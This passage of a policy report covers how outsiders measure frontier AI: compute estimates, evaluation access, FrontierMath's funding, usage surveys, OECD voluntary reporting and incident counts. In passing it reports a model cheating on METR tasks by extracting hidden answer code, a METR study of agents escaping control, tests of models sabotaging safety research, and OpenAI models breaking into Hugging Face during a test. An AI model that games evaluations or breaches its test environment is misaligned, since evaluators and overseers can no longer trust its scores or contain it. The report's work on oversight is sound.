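In the Omaha case, Epoch AI's staff counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and compared their result with the water flow stated in a permit. They report one other near-perfect match with a known cooling capacity. Where they had another reference figure, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of it. But they tuned the model on these reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misreading an image can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the staff first mistook the cooling equipment for another type and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which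 was impossible for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's errors were by far the largest for R1 and Trainium2, where it published its estimates before the company released a figure. Two cases are too few for an average, but they suggest that it is more realistic to expect errors of a factor of two or three than the 8% for Hopper. None of these tests involves the training compute of a closed frontier model. OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, so nobody outside the company can say whether the Speculative label is too cautious or not cautious enough.

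### What outsiders can't see

A developer can use the same chips to train a model and serve users on the same day, and nothing outside the building would change. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A developer could move a large share of its chips to training one model without any new construction, purchase or permit. The inability to see such a shift from outside is probably the most important gap in this evidence for a government worried about a sudden jump in capabilities.

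Many sites are also missing from Epoch AI's data centre records. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the records covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because the world total is itself an estimate from chip sales. Most of the recorded sites are in the United States. Data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no visible cooling fans. Even when a site is known, the contract showing who uses it is often secret.

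China is harder to observe than the United States because its substations are often inside buildings and outsiders may find no permit documents online. Epoch AI infers Chinese holdings of Nvidia chips from Nvidia's revenue in China and doesn't explicitly model smuggled chips. For Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, Epoch AI combines estimates from analysts, who disagree widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 of Huawei's main AI chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, but it is unclear how much of the fourfold gap that explains.

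Chinese developers' own documents add little information. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Among the notable developers, only Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) had disclosed training on Huawei chips. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too, but it doesn't say so in its technical reports. Comparisons of computing capacity therefore rely on a fairly good estimate for the United States and a poor one for China, so the size of the American lead is less certain than the usual charts suggest.

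### From chips to electricity

Estimates of AI's electricity use rely on much of the same evidence. To estimate the power a training run needs, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the rated power of each, then by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building. The 100,000 H100s that trained the invented model, at 700 watts each, would need about 138 megawatts. Running at full power for 90 days, they would use nearly 300 gigawatt-hours.

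Both multipliers come from company figures. The first is based on the specifications of an Nvidia server, which any buyer can check with a meter. The second is based on the efficiency figures Google publishes for its data centres, which are among the most efficient. For the peak power of whole sites, Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

The AI Index's figure of 29.6 gigawatts for AI data centres assumes that a site needs about 2.5 times the rated power of its chips. The factors that Epoch AI uses elsewhere would combine to between about 2.1 and 2.9, depending on the type of server and building. That range would put the total between 25 and 34 gigawatts even if the chip count were exactly right.

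Satellite images and permits can narrow this range because they show a site's power capacity without any assumption about its chips, but they don't show how much of that capacity the operator uses. At full load all year, 29.6 gigawatts would come to about 260 terawatt-hours, compared with about 155 at an average load of 60%. Epoch AI doesn't model how busy rented chips are, and an accurate consumption figure would require meter readings.

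## Test results and usage figures that developers hold

Satellite images and sales records can show how much computing power a developer has, but not what its models can do or how many people use them. Outsiders can reproduce only part of the developers' evidence on capabilities or usage.

### Reported, rerun and deep-access tests

A test score can come from the developer or from an outsider who reruns the test on the public product. The outsider needs the developer's help when a test requires something the public product doesn't offer, such as an unreleased version, a version without safeguards, or the model's full chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

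A developer and an outsider can honestly report different scores for the same model. To work on a computer, a model needs a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools and passes back the results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a basic one. A developer that uses a good scaffold will therefore report a higher score than an outsider who tests the same model with a simple one.

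Testing the public product also has problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that limits on requests can leave too few attempts for a reliable result. Outsiders also need lasting access to a model to replicate an old score. Getting that access would be a particular problem for a stocktake held every few years, because developers retire old models.

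Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access adds everything else, including the ability to train the model further. External evaluators often get only black-box access, and they can also have little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, for example, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators may miss a dangerous ability in a test that short.

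Deeper access doesn't guarantee a firm number either. In June 2026 METR (2026), the nonprofit whose measure of task length the UN panel cites, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task it could complete half the time depended on how METR treated these attempts:

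| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the long-term trend. Although METR had deep access for this evaluation, it also relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

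### Missing safety scores

Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine common capability tests and nine tests of safety, fairness and related qualities. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on the capability tests, but only five of 63 on the others.

| Model | Capability tests reported, of 9 | Safety and fairness tests reported, of 9 |
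|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, of 63 | 36 | 5 |

Stanford HAI notes that developers run internal safety tests but rarely publish results on a shared set of benchmarks. An empty entry therefore doesn't mean that a developer ignored safety, and a company that published a long report on its own safety tests could still have nine empty entries. The number of empty entries also depends on which benchmarks were chosen. One of the nine, MakeMePay, comes from OpenAI's public collection of tests, yet even OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has no entry for it.

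Six models have a capability score that a reviewer could compare with at least one other model's. Only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests, so a reviewer can't use that score to tell whether GPT-5.2 is safer than its rivals.

Outsiders could fill some of the gaps. BBQ, a test of social bias, has been public since 2021, and anyone with access to a model can run it. But the best-known public testing sites, including Epoch AI's, concentrate on reasoning, coding and mathematics, partly because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. A stocktake could pay for the missing tests on released models, probably for much less than a satellite survey of data centres would cost. Testing unreleased models would need the developers' consent.

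### What evaluators may see and publish

Some regulators have legal powers to evaluate models, but METR and the UK AI Security Institute have mostly relied on voluntary agreements. This fits the UN panel's remark that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share.

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR says it had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change its conclusions after their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

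METR got better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

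Any company could also leave the pilot without METR announcing it, so readers of the report cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. The companies with the worst results would have the strongest reason to leave, and a stocktake built on such reports could therefore have the same bias that the missing model sizes introduce.

METR takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free credits from them to run their models. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, according to METR, so a reviewer shouldn't treat the two as entirely separate sources. Money is probably not METR's main constraint, since its *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. *Updates* also describes two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information,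 but such incidents give developers a reason to limit what they share.

The UK institute is state-backed but still depends on companies' goodwill. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises it "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models, but the agreement lasts 36 months and isn't legally binding. Access also varies between companies. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, they could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence about GPT-5.

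The limits on what the UK AI Safety Institute publishes are partly its own choice. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), written under the institute's former name, says that it will publish only "a select portion" of its results and will leave out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. The institute keeps its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, which is sensible because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them. However, this confidentiality also prevents anyone else from rerunning the tests.

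For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. Its trends report then gave the public a summary of tests on more than 30 models, but it isn't meant to compare named models or developers. According to the report, the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every eight months. A stocktake could use this figure as one of the few indicators measured by a state, but couldn't trace it back to each model's score.

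### Who paid for FrontierMath

A tracker that writes its own tests needs somebody to pay for them. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath test in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose this. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it presented its o3 model in December. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that o3 had scored 25.2% on the test, while the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

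An Epoch AI contractor complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Most believed, according to the post, that only Epoch AI would use their work. Fortune (2025) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later said that the contract stopped it from naming OpenAI in public, but not from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

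The more serious concern is whether OpenAI could have used the problems to improve its score. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. He also pointed to a "holdout" set of problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce, noted that this set didn't exist yet. Epoch AI confirmed that it was still finalising 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

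A holdout set is a good but limited safeguard. If a model does much better on the 250 problems with known solutions than on the 50 held-out problems, its developer may have trained on the answers. With only 50 problems, though, chance alone can produce a large gap. For a model that scores about 25%, the gap would have to exceed roughly 13 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the holdout problems, although there is no evidence that it did.

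The first independent result on o3 was much lower than OpenAI's. When the company released the model in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version and got about 10%, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied* (2025). Epoch AI said that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The gap therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI misused the solutions, but it does show that Epoch AI was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its client. The contract lets Epoch AI test any model on the problems, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions to another tester.

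Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. It kept working for OpenAI, which commissioned a harder set of problems. Disclosure lets readers allow for the conflict of interest, but a stocktake would do better to pay for at least one major test itself and withhold the answers from every developer.

### Company logs and public surveys

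A developer's logs record what people did with its product, whereas surveys depend on what people remember. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of OpenAI's consumer product, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) ran an automated classifier on a sample of conversations that outsiders could not have obtained. They found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all use.

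A company's usage logs cover only its own service, so they can't show how many people use AI overall. They also count accounts, so one person with two accounts can appear twice. The company decides what counts as work and which customers to include.

Surveys have the opposite strengths to developers' usage figures. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people about using AI for companionship and emotional support.

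| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users of ChatGPT worldwide | Nearly one billion |
| Census Bureau | American businesses that use AI | About 25% |
| Gallup | American employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | American employees who use AI at work daily | 16% |
| UK AI Security Institute | British participants who used AI for emotional purposes in the past year | 33% |
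| UK AI Security Institute | British participants who do so weekly | 8% |

The Census Bureau figure counts businesses and the Gallup figure counts people, so they don't contradict each other. If a town has a factory with 900 workers and nine shops with ten workers each, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the town's businesses use AI, but 91% of its workers are employed by a business that does. Employees may also use a chatbot at work without their employer's knowledge. The Census Bureau figure is much lower than the 88% of organisations in Stanford's AI Index, probably in part because small firms make up most American businesses but carry less weight in surveys of executives.

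The time period matters just as much. Gallup's figure for use at least a few times a year is more than three times its figure for daily use. In the British survey, the figure for yearly use is about four times the figure for weekly use. If an assessment compared a company's weekly users with a survey's yearly users, most of the difference would come from the time period.

A survey can partly check a company's claim if both use the same definitions. Suppose a developer reports 30 million weekly users in a country with 60 million adults, equivalent to half the adult population. A random survey of 2,000 adults finds that 35% use the product weekly, with a margin of error of about two points. The gap is far too large to be chance. Duplicate accounts, teenage users or faulty memories could explain it, and the survey wouldn't show which, but it would give reviewers a reason to ask the company how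 it counts users.

A survey is a much weaker check on what people do with AI, because they may not remember how many of their requests concerned work, and may not want to admit asking a chatbot for emotional support. Only the developer has records that could settle such questions, and it decides which findings to publish.

### What OpenAI's economists could publish

In late 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces much of the article, which relied on four anonymous sources. They said the change had contributed to at least two employees leaving the economic research team, including Tom Cunningham, a co-author of the ChatGPT study. In a parting message, he reportedly wrote of a growing tension between rigorous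 analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. In a statement quoted by Briefly, a news digest, it described the team's work as rigorous analysis that covers disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company which puts AI into the world must also "build the solutions". That is a reasonable aim for a company, but a risky rule for choosing which research to publish, because a harm can be real before anyone has a solution.

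The team's reporting line adds to the concern. Gizmodo notes that its head, the economist Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, reportedly answers to OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Research had caused friction earlier too, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024).

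OpenAI has since published research on job losses. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18% of American jobs face a relatively higher risk of elimination in the near term, according to Morningstar. That is nearly 29 million of the country's roughly 160 million jobs. Even for those jobs, the economists considered reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* says the company wants to avoid both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. This research is evidence against a blanket ban on publishing bad news, but it doesn't refute a claim that the company had become more hesitant to do so.

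Selective release can mislead even if every published number is right. Suppose a company's economists finish ten studies about jobs, five with good news and five with bad. If the company publishes all five good ones and one bad one, five of the six published studies will be reassuring. A reviewer could check all six and find no mistakes. To detect the bias, the reviewer would need a list of the studies the company had started, preferably one made before anyone knew the results. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have published such a list, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's economists have left unpublished.

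## OECD.AI: voluntary company reports and incidents counted from the news

The OECD gives companies the same questionnaire about how they manage AI risks and publishes their answers together on OECD.AI, but it can't compel anyone to answer. It counts AI incidents from press reports and doesn't ask companies about them.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The questionnaire goes back to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. That October, the G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American policy group CAIDP. The code encourages 11 kinds of action, including identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. In 2024 the G7 gave the OECD the job of monitoring how companies apply the code, and the OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025.

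*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first 24 reports from the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). It counts 39 questions in the reporting form, in seven sections that range from risk identification and security to research spending. Most questions are open, and companies can write as much or as little as they like. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD says it expects a company to need three to four hours and tells it to leave out confidential or proprietary data. A developer that treats its training compute as proprietary must therefore leave it out.

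The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in its member states or in other countries that have joined its AI partnership or endorsed its AI recommendation. China doesn't seem to meet any of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues list 13 more countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose companies may not be able to submit reports.

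### Who has reported

On 30 November 2026 the OECD's register held 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in the first year had reported again. The table covers the better-known AI developers.

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged |
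| AI21 Labs | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No, but pledged |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No |

The number of reports rose by 40% in a year, but hardly any of the growth came from leading developers. The total is a better sign of which governments promoted the framework than of how open frontier developers are. In 2025 the largest group of reports, nine, came from organisations in Japan, which had started the process. French organisations submitted none that year and ten in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched a new version of the questionnaire in Paris in May. The reporting organisations include the operator of the Paris metro and a South Korean preparatory school that has reported in both years.

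Pledges are a poor guide to who will report. When the new version came out, 57 organisations had promised to use it, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The OECD (2026) named Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank among them. Six months later, only about 20 of the 57 had a 2026 report on the register, though more may follow because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

Companies are supposed to report at least every 12 months. All nine that hadn't renewed were past that limit by the end of November, Amazon by one month and AI21 Labs by eight. Most of the first-round reports appeared in April 2025, and the OECD published 31 of the 35 new ones on 2 October 2026. A stocktake that relied on the register in September 2026 would have used descriptions of company practice that were mostly 17 months old.

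### One question, three answers

The first question is how a company defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft answered it in April 2025, in submissions with the same title.

In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers one question with a single sentence that directs the reader to a section of its own Transparency Hub. It answers most of the other questions the same way.

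Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in three paragraphs a list of risks covering safety, privacy, security and accountability, and a separate set of capability thresholds for severe dangers. Some thresholds concern misuse, and others concern "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Google doesn't name the individual thresholds in those paragraphs.

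The answer in Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much longer. Microsoft names three capabilities that trigger extra checks: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with highly destructive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously. It says it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently reduce. The answer also contains the same paragraph twice, which is weak evidence that nobody at the OECD edits the reports.

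The answers show that Google and Microsoft both use capability thresholds. Readers can't tell whose are stricter, because neither answer gives a test result that would count as crossing one. Anthropic's practice might be stricter than either, but readers have to follow the link in its answer to compare. Anthropic also updates its hub with each model release, so anyone who wants to know what has changed since its 2025 submission, which refers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, needs an archived copy of the hub.

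The fourth question, whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks, allows only a yes or no answer. All three companies answered yes. These answers are directly comparable, but a reviewer can't tell from them whether a company studies every report or reads a few.

The rest of the first round had similar problems. Bogen and colleagues found that reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and that a third of them relied heavily on links. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. Most didn't clearly separate measures already in place from plans. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many questions are about whether a company does something, not how. The Brookings Institution, which published the review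 with the Center for Democracy & Technology, receives money from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which filed reports. Even so, the review is not flattering to large developers.

### What the OECD checks, and what it changed

The OECD's staff check that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They don't check whether the answers are true, but the company attests that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can delist a company that gave inaccurate information or acted against its own report, but its staff don't look for either, so a journalist, customer or employee would probably have to find the problem.

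Version 2.0 replaced many open questions with tick-boxes and sorted the questions by a company's role, such as model developer or deployer. These changes make the answers much easier to count. For example, a reviewer can now work out how many developers say they use outside experts for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But a ticked box doesn't show how much testing was done, since a company can tick it whether it hired two people for an afternoon or a team for six months.

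The new form also lists security measures for testing, including isolated test environments and restricted internet access. OpenAI's 2026 report is dated to the third quarter, when the company revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. A developer could truthfully tick the boxes for both measures and still have a similar breach, because a tick shows that a control exists but not how well it works.

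The change of format makes trends harder to follow. If 20 companies tick a box in 2026 for something that only 10 mentioned in free text in 2025, some of the other 10 may already have been doing it in 2025 without mentioning it. For many questions, 2026 is therefore the first year of a new series.

### What companies disclose elsewhere

Outside the framework, companies also tend to announce policies more readily than they report what they do. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined public disclosures and survey answers from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* summarises the results:

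- 43.7% publicly communicate an AI strategy or guidelines.
- 40% report that a board or committee oversees AI.
- 13% claim to follow a formal governance framework.
- 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.
- 72% don't report any assessment of AI's impact.

Some of the 72% may assess AI's impact privately, but an outsider can't tell them apart from companies that don't assess it. Developers' missing safety scores are ambiguous in the same way.

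Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) covers 50 large companies, half of them in technology. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that works with AI companies, including Google. Its reviewers read only formal documents, such as annual reports and official AI policies, and not websites or publicity. Companies were much more likely to discuss dangers to their own business than some of the effects on other people. The risk of breaking laws or facing liability over technology was covered by 84% of the companies, and cybersecurity and system failures by 80%. Only 32% covered AI's effects on workers, and 30% its harm to the environment.

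Almost none of the 50 companies' disclosures about AI's effects on people and society were quantitative. Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, who wrote the full review, counted a topic as covered if a company addressed it even briefly, and gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt, so their percentages probably overstate coverage. Readers can't use the percentages to track individual companies, because the reviewers removed the names and don't plan to repeat the review.

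As in the transparency index, the choice of companies affects the result. Partnership on AI found board involvement at 58% of the companies in its sample, compared with 40% in the UNESCO dataset. The definitions differ slightly, but a sample of large companies would probably score higher anyway.

### The argument over voluntary reporting

The OECD's case for voluntary reporting is partly practical. A post on its website argues that such reporting can be "agile and adaptive", and compares it with the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet. Version 2.0 is some evidence of this adaptability, since it added questions on AI agents within about 15 months of the first launch. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, told IT-Online that the simpler form would especially help small and medium-sized companies. Companies that took part also said writing a report helped them coordinate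 internally and compare themselves with others.

In its analysis of the first round of voluntary company reports, the OECD (2025) said that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. That may be true, but one round of self-reports can show an increase only if the companies described their own past accurately.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified" and argues that companies should state which risks they face and which measures address each one. Version 2.0 includes questions about how a company classifies risks and sets thresholds, but examples of where its own systems could be dangerous are optional. Saeri and colleagues searched public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 32% of the companies acknowledged no AI risk. Developers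 of general-purpose AI mentioned discrimination far more often (85%) than misalignment (15%), although the sample excludes developers not listed on a stock exchange.

Some speakers at the 2025 Paris AI summit thought laws might be necessary (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Saeri and colleagues point out that climate reporting also began with inconsistent voluntary documents, which researchers compared and a common framework later standardised. After Britain made emissions reports compulsory for listed companies, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

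On this view, the OECD's questionnaire is useful preparation because a future law could reuse its questions. It is a weak source for a stocktake today because it contains few quantities and some of the companies whose answers would matter most do not take part.

### How a news article becomes an incident

The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor doesn't depend on companies' willingness to report. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, while a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* and an earlier article by the OECD describe the main steps:

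1. Event Registry, a private news data service, collects articles from around the world.
2. Its software groups articles about the same happening into an "event".
3. An automated system decides whether the event is an AI incident or hazard.
4. The system labels it by country, sector, severity, type of harm and the people affected.
5. The OECD adds it to the public monitor, where users can filter and count the results.

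In 2024 the system worked from headlines, summaries and opening paragraphs, so it could easily miss that software had made a decision if the journalist mentioned this only near the end. Articles can also be grouped wrongly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI revealed its part in it, so software could reasonably count the two waves of articles as two separate break-ins.

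The AI Incident Database relies much more on people. Anyone can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes an AI incident and whether the database already has it. Editors can use context that an automated system lacks, but they can handle far fewer articles. A search of both collections for harms to workers, published in 2025, found 600 incidents in the OECD's monitor, based on 6,744 news reports, and 57 in the AI Incident Database. The 600 were labeled automatically, while researchers compiled the 57 themselves, so the gap doesn't mean the database missed 90% of cases.

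### Why the count can rise

The monitor counts an incident only if the press covers it and the system recognises it. Its count can therefore rise by the same amount whether harm, press coverage or recognition has increased.

| | Harmful events | Covered by the press | Recognised by the system | Incidents counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 60% | 120 |
| Year 2: more harm | 1,500 | 20% | 60% | 180 |
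| Year 2: more coverage | 1,000 | 30% | 60% | 180 |
| Year 2: better recognition | 1,000 | 20% | 90% | 180 |

A reader who sees only the last column can't tell which of the three happened. All three probably happen at once, since more people use AI each year, editors assign more reporters to it, and the OECD has changed its method. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method used before November 2024 separately. Unless the OECD reprocessed the older articles with the new method, counts from before and after that date aren't comparable. Running both methods on the same month of news would show how much the change affects the count.

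The number of articles scanned would help to separate a rise in harm from a rise in coverage, but the OECD gives different figures for it. The methodology page lists over 150,000 articles a day, while the earlier article lists 150,000 *sources* and over a million stories a day. If the higher daily figure is right, the monitor draws on at least six times as much news as the methodology page indicates.

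The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* partly avoids the problem by tracking 14 themes as shares of coverage. If the press doubles its reporting on every theme, the shares stay the same. However, a theme's share can fall even when its harms haven't. Suppose the monitor counts 100 reports on health and 100 on deepfakes one year, then 100 and 300 the next. Health's share drops from 50% to 25%, although the number of health reports is the same.

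Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. The OECD draws on "reputable international news outlets", which are unlikely to cover a faulty benefits system in a rural district unless it becomes a national scandal. Software also often recognises AI stories less accurately in languages with little training text. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 harmful events. In the first, the press covers 20% of them and the system recognises 60% of those, so the monitor shows 120 incidents. In the second, the figures are 2% and 30%, so it shows six. The second country looks 20 times safer. A government could also make its country look safer by restricting the press.

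The monitor is still good for finding examples of harm that companies would rather not publicise, but it is much less useful for measuring how often harm happens.

### If a supplier withdrew

Event Registry also supplies the news for several other series on OECD.AI. The OECD charts coverage of each of its AI principles and policy areas by counting AI articles whose headline or summary contains a related concept. It also scores the articles' tone from −1 to 1 by checking the first five sentences against a list of words with positive and negative values. A hopeful article about AI that finds cancers could get a low score because of its vocabulary.

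If Event Registry stopped supplying data, all of these series and the incident monitor would stop. A new supplier that covered different outlets and grouped articles differently would produce different counts, so the OECD would face the same break in its data as anyone who tried to restart Papers with Code. If the OECD also lost access to the old articles, it couldn't apply a new method to past years to make the series consistent.

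A supplier that keeps providing data can also disrupt a series by changing what it covers. If Event Registry added thousands of Spanish-language outlets, incidents in Latin America would appear to surge. The OECD would need to know the date of the change to warn its readers.

Losing Elsevier, another of OECD.AI's private suppliers, would probably do less lasting damage than losing LinkedIn, because research papers are public and other organisations index them. Only LinkedIn has its members' career histories, so the OECD would have to replace them with surveys or job adverts, which measure something else. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub, so it could cut off both sources at once, for the AI Index as well as the OECD.

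## Disclosure required by law, and the American rule that was revoked

Governments can require what the OECD and university researchers can only request. The United States did so for less than fifteen months.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The text, in Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models with possible security uses. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models that learned mainly from biological sequences. Companies had to report:

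- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numerical values it learns), and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself

Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, which outsiders otherwise have to work out. The threshold was 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do with 16-bit numbers or 50,000 with 8-bit ones. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster would take about 33 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

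The order also required the department to propose a rule that would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained large models on their machines. Those reports might have filled part of the gap in the data on Chinese developers.

### What the Commerce Department collected

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President demand reports from industry, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The government could therefore legally check what companies told it.

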